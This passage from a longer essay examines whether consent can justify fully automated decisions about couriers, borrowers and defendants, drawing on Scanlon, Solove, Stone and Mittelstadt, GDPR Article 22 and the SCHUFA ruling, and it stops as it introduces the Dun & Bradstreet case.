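The delivery company's terms might include a similar warning: "Our software may close your account if it detects fraud. It sometimes makes mistakes." The courier reads this and starts work. A year later, the software wrongly flags her detour around the closed bridge as fraud and closes her account.

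If her choice settles who is responsible, and her consent was valid, the company has a good defence. On Scanlon's view, it also matters what else the company did. It could have checked road closures, asked her about the detour before closing the account, or paid her while somebody looked into it. If it could have done these things at a modest cost and did none of them, the warning didn't fulfil the company's duty to her.

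The warning is also less useful to her than to the residents of the town, who can stay indoors for a day. She was riding honestly when the software made its mistake, so riding honestly can't protect her. Her only protection is not to take the job. The waste also had to be moved, whereas the company didn't have to close accounts before anyone had looked at them. The company does have to stop cheats, which explains why it investigates couriers but not why it leaves the whole investigation to software.

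If what matters is having a choice, as Scanlon holds, a courier who never read the terms may still be bound by them, provided she should reasonably have understood what she was accepting. Scanlon discusses a computer user who clicks "Agree" on a long document and then wonders whether he has signed over half his income to Bill Gates. He probably hasn't, since nobody would expect that of a software update, but he can't escape every duty by saying that he didn't mean to accept it. How far a click binds someone depends partly on the stakes and on the burden others would bear if such agreements were ignored.

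Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks both views go wrong. In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), he points out that the warning didn't help the curious woman, because it made her go. Scanlon answers that people in general have reason to want a warning. Voorhoeve replies that the officials can often predict that a particular warning will tempt somebody, even if they don't know whom, and should take that into account.

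Voorhoeve objects to the forfeiture view with an example in which a town must choose between two policies for a hazardous site. If it warns everybody, one curious woman will visit the site anyway and develop incurable emphysema. If it covers the site, exposure will cause only a week's cough, but the town won't be able to afford to warn everyone, and one uninformed walker will get the cough. On the forfeiture view, the town should choose the warnings, because the walker could complain about his cough, while the woman, having been warned, couldn't complain about her emphysema. Voorhoeve finds this plainly wrong, because people have a claim to some protection from their own bad choices.

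A platform with a limited budget might face the same choice. It could spend the money on unmissable warnings that software suspends accounts, or on paying suspended couriers until an employee has checked their cases. If it buys the warnings, every courier will know the risk, but some honest ones will still lose a month's income. Paying suspended couriers would leave some unaware of the software, but a mistake would cost them little. Voorhoeve's example suggests that the platform should pay the couriers, although it should buy the warnings if consent alone determined whether the suspensions were acceptable.

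Zofia Stemplowska, a political theorist, raises a further doubt in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*. Telling a two-year-old that a biscuit is poisoned doesn't protect her from it, because everyone knows that she may eat it anyway. Stemplowska thinks that many adults are in a similar position when others can predict that they will ignore a warning. A platform is unusually well placed to predict this, because it can measure how long each new courier spends on the page with the terms.

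She also notes that, on Scanlon's account, a person who can't complain that a harm occurred may still have a claim to help with it. The woman who climbed the fence, for example, may be entitled to medical care. So even if the courier validly accepted the risk of a mistake, she hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company refuse to correct it when she sends the photograph of the barrier.

### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

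The borrower agreed to one decision with two possible results, so she knew roughly what she was consenting to. A courier agrees to something much more open, because the company may retrain its software, buy new data or find a use for her location records that nobody had thought of when she joined. Even an honest company couldn't tell her about all of this in advance.

Kim and Routledge take this problem from medicine. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that doctors can never describe a treatment and its risks in complete detail. A hospital that removes tissue during an operation, for instance, may not know that researchers will want it later. If consent had to cover everything when the patient signs, nobody could give it. Kim and Routledge conclude that consent also works as an invitation to trust. The patient accepts that the doctor will have to make decisions nobody has described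 to her, and the doctor promises to make them by rules she could expect.

On their account, a person can reasonably trust a company only if she has some evidence that it will answer for what it does. A promise to explain itself afterwards provides such evidence. They argue for two kinds of explanation:

- A remedial explanation is for people whom the company has harmed or wronged. It tells them what happened and why, so that they can see what needs correcting and who should correct it. Compensation alone isn't enough, because a proper apology also includes an account of what the wrongdoer did.
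- An updating explanation is for anyone whose data the company uses, whether or not it has harmed her. Trust should change with the evidence, and she can't decide whether to keep trusting the company if she doesn't know what it has been doing.

One example is the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times that of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs said that it didn't make decisions based on factors like gender. Jamie Hansson still didn't know how the software had set her limit, so she couldn't tell whether anything needed correcting.

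Kim and Routledge explain well why people can consent to a process whose results nobody can predict. A patient does this when she lets a surgeon deal with whatever he finds. But a promise to explain is easy to make, and couriers can't easily check whether the explanation is true. The explanation also comes after their location records have been used, too late to permit a use that their consent didn't cover.

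Kim and Routledge say that the patient in their medical example should be able to veto later uses of her tissue. An updating explanation seems to matter largely because it helps her decide when to use that veto. A courier who would lose her job by using her veto gains much less from the explanation. Kim and Routledge consider deriving the right to an explanation from a right to withdraw, and answer that trust explains why people need either right. They also concede that a right to an explanation can't fundamentally fix companies whose business depends on selling people's data and manipulating them.

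Their argument is also limited because it assumes that someone is asking for consent, and they accept that a right to an explanation loses much of its basis when consent is unnecessary. A court doesn't ask for a man's consent before sentencing him, so any right he has to an explanation must rest on something other than consent.

### Choosing to go without an explanation

People who defend explanations usually appeal to autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. The philosopher Francisco Lara thinks that autonomy may sometimes support the use of systems that don't explain their decisions. In *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* (2025), he accepts that black-box systems do in principle erode the autonomy of the people they judge, but he argues that this doesn't make every unexplained decision wrong. In his view, the opposite conclusion depends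 on particular readings of three criteria, which he calls agential, justificatory and normative. He offers more flexible readings and derives from them three principles for regulating such systems.

The borrower's consent might justify using a program that gives no reasons. Suppose the bank has two programs. One gives reasons and wrongly refuses 8 of every 100 creditworthy applicants, while the other gives none and wrongly refuses 4. She cares about her roof and has no interest in credit scoring. If she picks the program that gives no reasons, she is directing her own life according to her priorities, and a rule requiring reasons would double her chance of a wrongful refusal.

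Whether consent is enough depends largely on why there is no explanation. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* distinguishes several sources of opacity. An organisation may not disclose that it uses AI or how its system works, the person entitled to an explanation may lack the expertise to understand it, or the system may be too complicated even for experts. The borrower's choice makes sense in the last case, because she gets better odds in exchange for giving up reasons that nobody has. If the bank knows the reasons but withholds them, she gets nothing in return for giving them up.

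The argument also works only if black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models on loans. Otherwise, the borrower gains nothing by giving up the reasons for a decision. She would also want to know who measured the 4 and the 8. Her choice covers only one loan, but a person who accepted unexplained decisions about her credit, job and housing all at once would find it hard to plan around any of them, so an argument from autonomy gets weaker as the decisions add up.

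### Rights that are not hers to give up

A person's consent can release others only from duties she has the power to waive. As Kim and Routledge put it, if she never had the moral power to allow an act, nobody can obtain her consent to it. A passenger can accept the risk of riding with a drunk driver only for herself, not for the people on the pavement.

A private loan mostly concerns the bank and the borrower. If the bank owes anyone a human decision, it owes it to the borrower, so she seems free to waive it.

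Suppose a court makes a similar offer to a man who has pleaded guilty. Software can sentence him today, or a judge can sentence him in three months, and the law sets the same maximum either way. He chooses the software. One problem is that he may have to spend the three months in jail, which would be a much greater burden than the borrower's three-day wait. But even if he were free on bail and in no hurry, many people would still think that he can't make the sentence acceptable by agreeing to it.

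The explanation may be that other people also have a claim to a proper sentence. The victim has an interest in it, and so does the public, in whose name the court punishes the defendant. Other defendants have an interest in similar treatment for similar crimes. A defendant can waive some important protections, as he does when he pleads guilty and gives up a trial. But giving up his own chance to contest the charge doesn't release the court from its duty to the public to punish him only for good reasons.

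Grant and colleagues imagine jurors going home while software predicts their votes. If this deprives the defendant of something the court owed only to him, he could presumably consent to it. If citizens also owe it to each other to take responsibility for punishment, his consent isn't enough. The example doesn't settle which is right, and people who share the intuition that something has gone wrong may disagree.

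People also cannot waive some rights in private dealings. If job applicants could sign away their protection against discrimination, every employer who wanted to discriminate would ask them to, and anyone who refused would look like a troublemaker. The right therefore protects each applicant only if none of them can waive it. The same may be true of the courier's claim to have somebody check her case before she loses her income, since a platform could put a waiver in its standard terms and every courier would have to accept it.

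A libertarian would reject most of this. Scanlon attributes to Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, the view that we have done enough for people as long as we haven't violated their basic rights, such as those over their bodies and property. On this view, the company didn't owe the courier a job. It offered her one on certain terms, she was free to turn it down, and the offer left her no worse off. Larry Alexander, writing about consent in general, argues in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)* that a person who can't change others' obligations by consenting isn't fully autonomous. If so, every right that the law forbids the courier to waive takes away some of her control over her own life. And if the company has to pay staff to check each closure, it may pay couriers less, when some of them would rather take the risk for higher pay.

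The libertarian reply is strongest against a ban that would stop the borrower from choosing the software, and Scanlon's account gives no reason for such a ban either. The reply offers less support to a court that wants to sentence people by software, because a libertarian has good reason to distrust a state that asks people in its custody to sign away their protections.

Scanlon and libertarians such as Nozick really do disagree about the courier. Scanlon replies to Nozick that a series of voluntary bargains can leave somebody with almost any set of alternatives, good or bad, and that her choice among them makes the result legitimate only if they were good enough. He doesn't deny that people make free choices or deserve credit for them. A libertarian will say that this reply assumes a theory of fair shares in what should be a question about consent. Scanlon admits that his answer partly restates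 the dispute, but thinks it correctly identifies what the dispute is about. Both sides value the courier's choice, but they disagree about how good her other options had to be before the company could rely on it.

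## What makes consent to an automated decision invalid or insufficient?

The borrower with the leaking roof could read everything she needed in a few minutes and go to a loan officer if she didn't like what she read. Most people who click "I agree" know less than she did and have fewer choices. Their consent may be invalid, so that it gives the company no permission. It may also be valid but insufficient, because the decision affects people who never agreed to it or requires a kind of power that one person can't hand over. A company can often fix invalid consent by asking in a better way, but this doesn't make insufficient consent sufficient.

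### People who promised a kidney

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people read what they agree to. They asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, describe a similar experiment run in June 2017 on 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Both groups could either open the privacy policy or agree to it with one click, but everyone had to open the terms of service.

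| | Students | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 78% |
| Average time on the policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91% |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83% |

At an ordinary reading speed, the policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read and the terms at least 15 minutes. The students' terms let NameDrop share their data with employers and the National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment. Almost all the students (98%) missed this. The older group's terms demanded a kidney within six months, and only four people mentioned it when asked about their concerns.

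Another, less absurd clause in the older group's privacy policy let NameDrop pass data to companies that build products for judging whether people are eligible for jobs, loans, insurance or university places, or how the criminal justice system should treat them. NameDrop accepted no liability for the resulting decisions. Of the 500 participants, 457 agreed to the policy.

The participants were taking a survey and had little at stake, and anyone who noticed the kidney clause could assume that no court would enforce it. People may read more carefully before they sign up for work. Of the 112 older participants who opened the privacy policy, 43 then rejected it. Perhaps what they saw put them off, or only wary people open privacy policies.

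Scanlon's view partly supports holding people responsible for skipping the terms. Someone who had a fair chance to read them may be bound by what she should have expected to find there. A bank's customer might expect software to assess her credit, but hardly anyone would expect a social network to influence a bail hearing.

A more constructive reply is to make sure people understand before their agreement counts. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) would require companies to produce reliable evidence that a person understands the important terms. They point out that companies already do something similar in online ethics training. A delivery app could ask a new courier what happens to her account if the software flags a trip, and not let her start until she answers correctly. Frischmann and Rajtmajer say their preliminary experiments show such tests are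 feasible. They also worked on *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment on the idea.

### What a careful reader still can't find out

No test can cover uses of a courier's data that even an honest company can't foresee. Suppose she shares her location so that the app can send her nearby orders. A year later, the company's analysts notice that couriers who stop regularly near a certain clinic miss more shifts, and they add this to the excellence score. She knew that the app recorded each stop, but she had no way of knowing that where she stopped would later affect her score.

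Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks experts can't overcome this problem either. In *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024), he writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy he still can't tell whether he should use a smart doorbell or let many apps see his location. To find out, he would have to question a company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine its algorithms and the data behind them, then do the same for thousands of other companies. Nišević, Sears and colleagues also warn in *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR* that people may not understand the consequences of an automated decision even after a clear explanation.

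Requiring people to understand how a model works may be too strict a condition for consent. Most patients don't know how an anaesthetic works, but they can still agree to one if they know roughly how often it goes wrong and how badly. A platform could tell couriers that, for example, it closed 2,000 accounts last year and reopened 300 of them after complaints. That would be more useful to a new courier than a description of the model.

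A courier can consent to an automated decision without understanding the software, just as a patient can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding how it works, if she knows the risk and the company uses the software only as she agreed. This comparison holds only while the system stays the same and does one job, so the company would have to ask for her consent again before each major change.

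### The passenger who woke up at sea

Some philosophers have argued that people consent to their government by continuing to live under it. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, even though others carried him aboard while he slept and he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

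A courier who chose to join a platform may still have little choice about accepting automated decisions later. Suppose she downloaded the app when dispatchers still checked every account closure, then bought an electric bike on credit and gave up her other job. Two years later, the app shows her new terms under which software will close accounts, with a button marked "Accept". By then, leaving would mean losing her income while she still owes money on the bike.

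Someone who reads the terms may still have little choice about accepting them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes three ways people can be subjected to automated decisions involuntarily. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk score. Every provider in a sector may use similar software. Or an alternative may exist but be out of reach, as when a school without algorithmic admissions is too far away to attend. People with little money usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the least likely to have given valid consent.

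Consent can be valid even when the alternatives are terrible. A man with a burst appendix could die without an operation, yet we accept his consent to one as valid. If desperation always made consent invalid, doctors could never get valid consent from the people who need them most.

But the surgeon asks the man to accept only what the cure requires. If she refused to operate unless he also let her sell the film of his operation, his consent to the film would look worthless, because she'd be using his need for surgery to get something the surgery doesn't require. The courier's case depends on which of these two demands it resembles. The job probably does require some check for fraud. Closing accounts before anyone has looked at them is an extra condition, unless the company can show that it couldn't run the service otherwise.

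The European Data Protection Board, which brings together European data protection authorities, took a similar view of employment in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It said employers usually can't rely on workers' consent, because workers are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing the consequences. The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. For example, if a film crew comes to an office, the employer can ask staff for permission to film them if anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day.

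An employer can easily give workers who don't want to be filmed another desk for the day a film crew is in the office. For a courier who refuses automated fraud checks, the equivalent would be a dispatcher who reviews her trips, with no reduction in her pay or the orders she receives. Lawmakers can also choose not to leave such matters to consent, as the EU did in parts of its Platform Work Directive.

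The problem extends beyond software. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that American law as a whole has come to rely more on consent while doubts have grown about whether consent is feasible or has the moral force people expect of it. They trace both trends to the rise of neoliberalism. If they are right, a court that accepts the courier's click is following a habit learned from many other kinds of contract.

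### Too many questions

Even someone who is free to refuse and able to understand may not have time to consider every request. Solove cites a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, which estimated that reading privacy notices would take about 201 hours a year, or five working weeks. The notices have grown longer since.

A choice is poor evidence of what a person wants if it changes with the number of clicks required. People who can't weigh every request tend to do whatever is easiest. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw online. Users accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the design didn't steer them. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted users towards whatever was easier to reach, and many closed the banner without choosing anything.

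The law professors Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, distinguish unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent. They also give three conditions under which digital consent is most likely to be valid:

- People face the choice infrequently.
- They can vividly imagine the harm that might follow.
- They have reason to choose consciously and seriously.

The roof loan meets all three conditions, while a cookie banner meets none. Signing up as a courier meets two, because the courier does it rarely and it matters to her. It may not meet the third, since on her first day she is more likely to be thinking about her first order than about a closed bridge.

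A defender of consent could use these conditions to answer the objection about scale. Most people apply for only a few loans, jobs or benefits in a year. If companies had to ask for consent only before consequential decisions, people could give each request some thought.

The data behind an automated decision may come from hundreds of minor agreements made earlier. NameDrop's users encountered a clause about loans and jobs when they joined the social network. By the time one of them applied for a mortgage, it would be too late to reconsider. Asking for consent to everything at once is no better. Solove describes how Netflix lobbied Congress to let customers consent once to the sharing of every video they watch for two years, where the law had required consent for each one. Customers who agree may forget that they will want to keep some of those videos private.

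Governments routinely estimate the burden a rule will place on firms before they pass it. Ella Corren wants regulators to also count the burden that consent requests place on individuals. A rule that costs a company little because it makes millions of people click through a form would then be counted as more burdensome.

### Weak consent with weak effects

Solove concludes that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. But he doesn't want the government to decide every use instead, since some people are glad to trade their data for a discount or to let an app track them. He calls this the consent dilemma, because neither relying on consent nor doing without it works.

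His way out is to stop treating consent as all or nothing. What he calls "murky consent" would give a company only a limited permission that a regulator or court could easily take away. The company would also have four duties:

- It must obtain consent appropriately. The greater the risk, the more it must do to slow people down and get a considered answer, and it may never use trickery.
- It must not thwart reasonable expectations. A surprising use of data isn't permitted merely because the privacy notice mentions it.
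- It must be loyal, which means putting people's interests before its own.
- It must not impose unreasonable risks on them or on society. As Solove says, a person can agree to be a firefighter but can't agree to buy dangerously flammable products.

Solove limits his argument to personal data, so it needs some adjustment to apply to automated decisions. The duties to respect reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risk carry over well. A courier might reasonably expect the app to check her trips for fraud, but losing her income at once over an uncertain score looks like an unreasonable risk when a short delay would avoid it. The duty of loyalty fits poorly, because a company detects fraud to protect itself and its customers, not the person committing it.

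Even if the company's duties limit it to what is reasonable, there is still a reason to ask the courier for consent. A use of data that is reasonable for most couriers may be unacceptable to one of them, and asking gives her a chance to say no. That reason disappears if she would lose her job for saying no.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer object to tolerating murky consent. They think the law should change people's rights only when those people have actually consented. The two proposals could still apply to different decisions. Testing people's understanding would be tiresome on every website, but it suits the few decisions that could leave someone without a home or a job. Elettra Bietti's *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) would leave less room for either proposal, because it denies that consent can reasonably be taken to transform the relationships it is supposed to reshape. Bietti adds that the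 habit of relying on notice and consent makes people resist the alternatives.

### What other people agreed to

Even when one person has fully consented to the use of their data, a company can use that data to make decisions about someone else, because profiling judges people partly by the records of others. Nišević and colleagues describe a hiring program at Amazon that marked women down because the company had hired few of them in the past. Belonging to a chess club counted in an applicant's favour, but being president of a "women's chess club" counted against her. Her consent to the use of her own CV would not have prevented this, because the bias came from other people's records.

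Refusing to share data doesn't necessarily protect a loan applicant. Suppose a lender offers cheaper loans to applicants who let its software read their bank statements. Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 refuse, and 24 of those 200 would fail to repay. The lender can't tell which, so it charges all 200 for a 12% risk. At that price, 100 of the reliable ones give in and share their statements. The 24 who would fail to repay are now among only 100 refusers, so the lender raises the price to match a 24% risk.

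One woman who still refuses to share her bank statements has always repaid her debts, but the statements show payments to a divorce lawyer. Her loan gets more expensive each time somebody else agrees to share theirs, even though the lender has tricked nobody and every agreement may be valid.

Something similar can happen to couriers, since Foodinho's excellence score compared them with each other and rewarded work in peak hours. If most of them agree to work every Saturday night, a courier who stays home with her children falls behind even though her own work hasn't changed.

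People's choices affect others all the time, but the woman with the divorce lawyer can't refuse the conclusion that the lender draws from her silence. In a drug trial, by contrast, volunteers agree to take part, and doctors use the results to treat patients who would have refused to take part. Those patients have no complaint, since they can turn down the drug.

Banning everyone from sharing bank statements would harm some applicants, such as a recent immigrant with no credit history who has no other way to prove that she pays her rent. A better rule would restrict what the lender may infer from a refusal to share them. It would protect people who keep their records private and still let others show theirs. An individual applicant can't create this rule by consenting or refusing, because it has to bind the lender in its dealings with everyone.

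### A fair decision by someone with no right to make it

None of the earlier remedies addressed the courier's complaint that the company had no right to this power over her. Consent seems better suited to addressing it, because people often agree to give others power over them, as footballers do with referees.

Stone and Mittelstadt explain why making the system fair and accurate wouldn't resolve the complaint. Following Seth Lazar, they separate the question of who may hold power from the questions of how that person should use it and for what ends. Fairness and accuracy concern how someone uses power, while legitimacy concerns whether they were entitled to it. Someone might be much better with money than his spendthrift friend and want only what is best for him, but that doesn't entitle him to take over the friend's bank account.

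The example is persuasive partly because the friend can manage his own money. The courier can't be the judge of whether she cheated, so somebody else has to decide, and accuracy seems a good reason to prefer one judge to another. Some philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, connect legitimacy with good results. But while accuracy may help us choose among people who could be entitled to decide, it doesn't make anyone eligible. A neighbour with a perfect record of spotting cheats still couldn't close her account on his own initiative.

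Stone and Mittelstadt don't think every automated system needs a new source of authority, since the law already allows companies to hire and fire, and lenders to set terms. The question of authority arises when automation brings in new decision-makers or changes what the old ones can do. COMPAS, for instance, gave a software company influence over who goes to jail, and the Spanish company that supplied Foodinho's platform may have had some influence over which couriers kept their accounts.

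Stone and Mittelstadt think that when much is at stake, the courier's consent usually can't give all these people the authority they need, because it is involuntary, as already described, and because the system is opaque. Companies often don't reveal that they use such a system, and nobody can consent to something she doesn't know about. When they do reveal it, the workings may be too complicated for most people to understand, and people would also need to know about the training data and the likely results. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent is at best suitable for less consequential decisions.

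High stakes undermine consent to an automated decision mainly by making it hard to refuse. The borrower with the leaking roof consented to an automated decision about an $8,000 loan, which is a serious matter, but her bank had made refusing much easier by offering a loan officer at the same rate. It therefore seems slightly too strong to say that high stakes make consent insufficient. Few couriers get a similar offer, so the claim probably holds for them.

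Public justification is one of two other sources of authority that Stone and Mittelstadt consider. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it is used in accordance with a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Binns has suggested extending this idea to disputes about automated decisions, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it would settle enough of them. A risk score needs a threshold, for example, and shared principles don't determine where to set it. Reasonable people can agree that courts should treat defendants as equals and still disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may jail in order to hold one dangerous one.

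Stone and Mittelstadt have more hope for democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and within what limits. This doesn't require a referendum on every algorithm. Legislatures could authorise automated decisions as they already authorise insurers to sell policies, subject to capital requirements and bans on discrimination, while leaving individual premiums to the companies. Real democracies fall short of the ideal because rich people have more political influence than poor people, but Stone and Mittelstadt think an imperfect process can still confer some legitimacy.

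A statute setting out when platforms may suspend accounts would address the complaint about power better than clicking to accept terms does, since the company couldn't write the rules itself. It would work less well for a courier who has recently arrived from abroad and can't vote. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that democratic authorisation doesn't guarantee fair results. A parliament could let platforms close accounts without a hearing, and the courier would still have good reason to say that nobody had listened to her.

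### Why the state can't ask for permission

A tax office, unlike a company, can't leave people alone when it lacks their valid consent. Its demands have to bind people who would refuse, because a tax that needed individual consent would raise money only from the willing. If the office uses the same software on everyone regardless of their answer, their agreement changes nothing, for the reason Dempsey gave about the bank that ignores a refusal. So individual consent can't be the source of the state's right to coerce people, whether or not its decisions are automated.

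People don't consent to a decision just by staying in the country, as Hume's example of a passenger shows: he was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Many people can't afford to leave their country, and most of those who can would still be subject to a tax office in the country they moved to.

A woman who needs benefits to pay her rent has no other welfare office to turn to, so her consent may not be freely given, even though nobody has to apply for benefits. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines say that public authorities are unlikely to be able to rely on consent, because of the imbalance of power. The guidelines allow modest exceptions, such as a town asking residents whether they want e-mail updates about roadworks, since those who decline can find the same information elsewhere.

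Consent would also make the state treat people unequally. Suppose a welfare office pays applicants two weeks sooner if they waive the right to have an official check a refusal. Applicants with no savings would sign the waiver. Two families with the same claim would then get different protection because one was poorer, even though the system is meant to help the poor.

An applicant who prefers the software should be allowed to choose it, as long as the law gives the office the power to decide and both routes are decent. Her choice then determines which lawful procedure she gets, but the office's authority over her claim comes from the law and would be the same if she had expressed no preference.

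### Which defects would a better sign-up page cure?

A conscientious platform could rewrite its terms in plain language, test whether couriers understand them, let couriers choose a human decision-maker without being disadvantaged, and allow them to change their minds at any time. These measures would fix some of the defects in the couriers' consent but not others.

| Defect | What would help | What would remain |
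|---|---|---|
| People don't read the terms | Plain terms and a test of understanding | Little, if the company asks rarely |
| Nobody can foresee later uses | Limits on use, published error rates and a new request after major changes | Unexpected findings, and more requests |
| Refusal costs the job or the loan | A human route at the same pay or price | Little, if the route is real |
| There are too many requests | Asking only about consequential decisions | Earlier, minor agreements that supply the data |
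| Other people's agreement affects those who refuse | Rules on what companies may infer | The whole problem, if consent is the only remedy |
| A public authority coerces people | Authority from law | The whole problem, if consent is the only remedy |

Some remedies for flawed consent undermine others. Asking people again whenever the software changes keeps their consent specific, but it also adds to the requests they click away. A courier who withdraws consent after a year and has a human decide instead can stop the software from making later decisions about her, but the company may already have trained it on her trips and be using it to judge her colleagues.

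Writing plain terms costs the platform very little, but offering a human alternative is expensive, because the platform would need enough trained dispatchers to handle every courier who chose it, without making them wait or sending them fewer orders. To get valid consent to its automated closures, the platform would therefore have to build much of the human process it had hoped to avoid by getting consent.

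## How far does the law let notice or consent stand in for a human decision?

To get valid consent to automated closures, a platform would have to offer couriers a human who could decide instead. Lawmakers disagree on whether companies must provide a human regardless of what the courier agrees to. In the European Union, explicit consent can make a fully automated decision lawful, but the company must still let the person turn to a human afterwards. British law usually doesn't require consent. California lets many companies choose between offering an opt-out before the decision and a human appeal after it, and Colorado's new law deals mostly with what happens after a decision goes against someone.

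### Article 22, one paragraph at a time

The European rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It has four paragraphs:

1. People have "the right not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.
2. There are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has given her explicit consent.
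3. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must protect the person's rights and interests. At the least, she must be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.
4. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. Either way, she must have suitable safeguards.

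Consent therefore allows a company to automate a decision under the second paragraph, but it doesn't remove the safeguards in the third. If the borrower with the leaking roof ticks a box agreeing that software alone will decide on her loan, the bank may let the software refuse her. She can still ask an employee to review the refusal, explain her finances and dispute the result. The bank couldn't add a clause waiving those rights, because the third paragraph applies even when a company has her consent.

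Article 22 fits Scanlon's view of choice better than the forfeiture view. On the forfeiture view, agreeing to the software would settle who was responsible for the result, and the borrower would have no claim to a second look. Under Article 22 her choice counts, but the bank also has to protect her from some of its consequences. The GDPR also lets her withdraw consent for the future. A court judging whether she consented freely must consider whether the bank made the loan conditional on a use of her data that the loan didn't require, as a surgeon might make an operation conditional on permission to sell the film of it.

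Notice isn't one of the three exceptions. Other articles of the GDPR require a company to tell people that software will decide about them, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. But a company that does all this still breaks the law if it has no contract, statute or consent to rely on. Consent can replace the human decision, but only until the person asks for a human.

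The contract exception may matter more than consent, since a company that can use it doesn't need separate agreement. But it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which might be unable to find suitable candidates without software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The courier's platform would have a weaker case. If its software flags 600 accounts a month and a dispatcher needs 20 minutes to check each one, the checks would take 200 hours a month, or a little more than one full-time job. It's hard to call automation necessary just because it saves the platform that salary.

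When a statute authorises the decision, the third paragraph doesn't apply, and the statute must contain suitable safeguards. A tax office can act without a taxpayer's consent, which makes sense if the state's authority comes from law. The taxpayer's protection depends on how well the legislature wrote the statute.

### A ban, or a right that somebody has to use?

For years, lawyers disagreed about what the first paragraph does. It uses the word "right" and is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object to certain uses of data. On one reading, which the legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended in 2021, a company may automate its decisions until somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party read the paragraph as a general prohibition that protects people whether or not they act.

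The exception for consent seems to support reading the rule as a prohibition. If the platform could go ahead whenever a courier stayed silent, it would have little reason to obtain her explicit agreement. A defender of the other reading can answer that her agreement would still stop her from objecting later. The wording alone doesn't quite settle which reading is right.

Whether Article 22 is a right to object or a prohibition makes a large practical difference. Suppose a platform has 1,000 couriers, of whom 30 have heard of Article 22 and 10 object. A right to object would require the platform to change its process only for those 10, while a prohibition would require it to have a lawful ground for all 1,000. Nearly everybody who joined NameDrop missed a clause demanding a child or a kidney, so a right that people must discover and use would probably protect very few of them.

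In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle. The prohibition applies without individuals having to invoke it.

### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant identified only as OQ. SCHUFA had supplied the lender with a score, a numerical estimate of how likely OQ was to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

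If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had no way to get an explanation of the score. The lender that made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA did know, but it said it had made no decision, so it would not have owed OQ the explanations required for an automated one. The courier had the same problem when the help desk sent her to the manager, who sent her to the supplier.

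The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision whenever the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The referring German court had found that, for consumer loans, too low a score led to refusal in almost every case. Even if a clerk at the lender signed the refusal, the score had practically determined the result before she saw the file.

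The Court didn't specify how strong a score's influence on a decision has to be. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score surely draws strongly on it. This is much less clear for a bank that refuses 55 of every 100 after looking at their savings and employment. The judgment concerned a credit agency, but the same reasoning might cover a software supplier whose fraud score a delivery platform always follows.

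The ruling also makes consent harder to rely on. If the score is a decision, the agency itself needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the loan applicant, and she may never have heard of it. Her agreement with the bank doesn't obviously extend to the agency, so the agency needs either a statute that authorises its scores or her explicit consent. The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether Germany's statute on credit scoring qualified.

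### What counts as an explanation

In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit information. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached its assessment. The dispute about how much it had to reveal went to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

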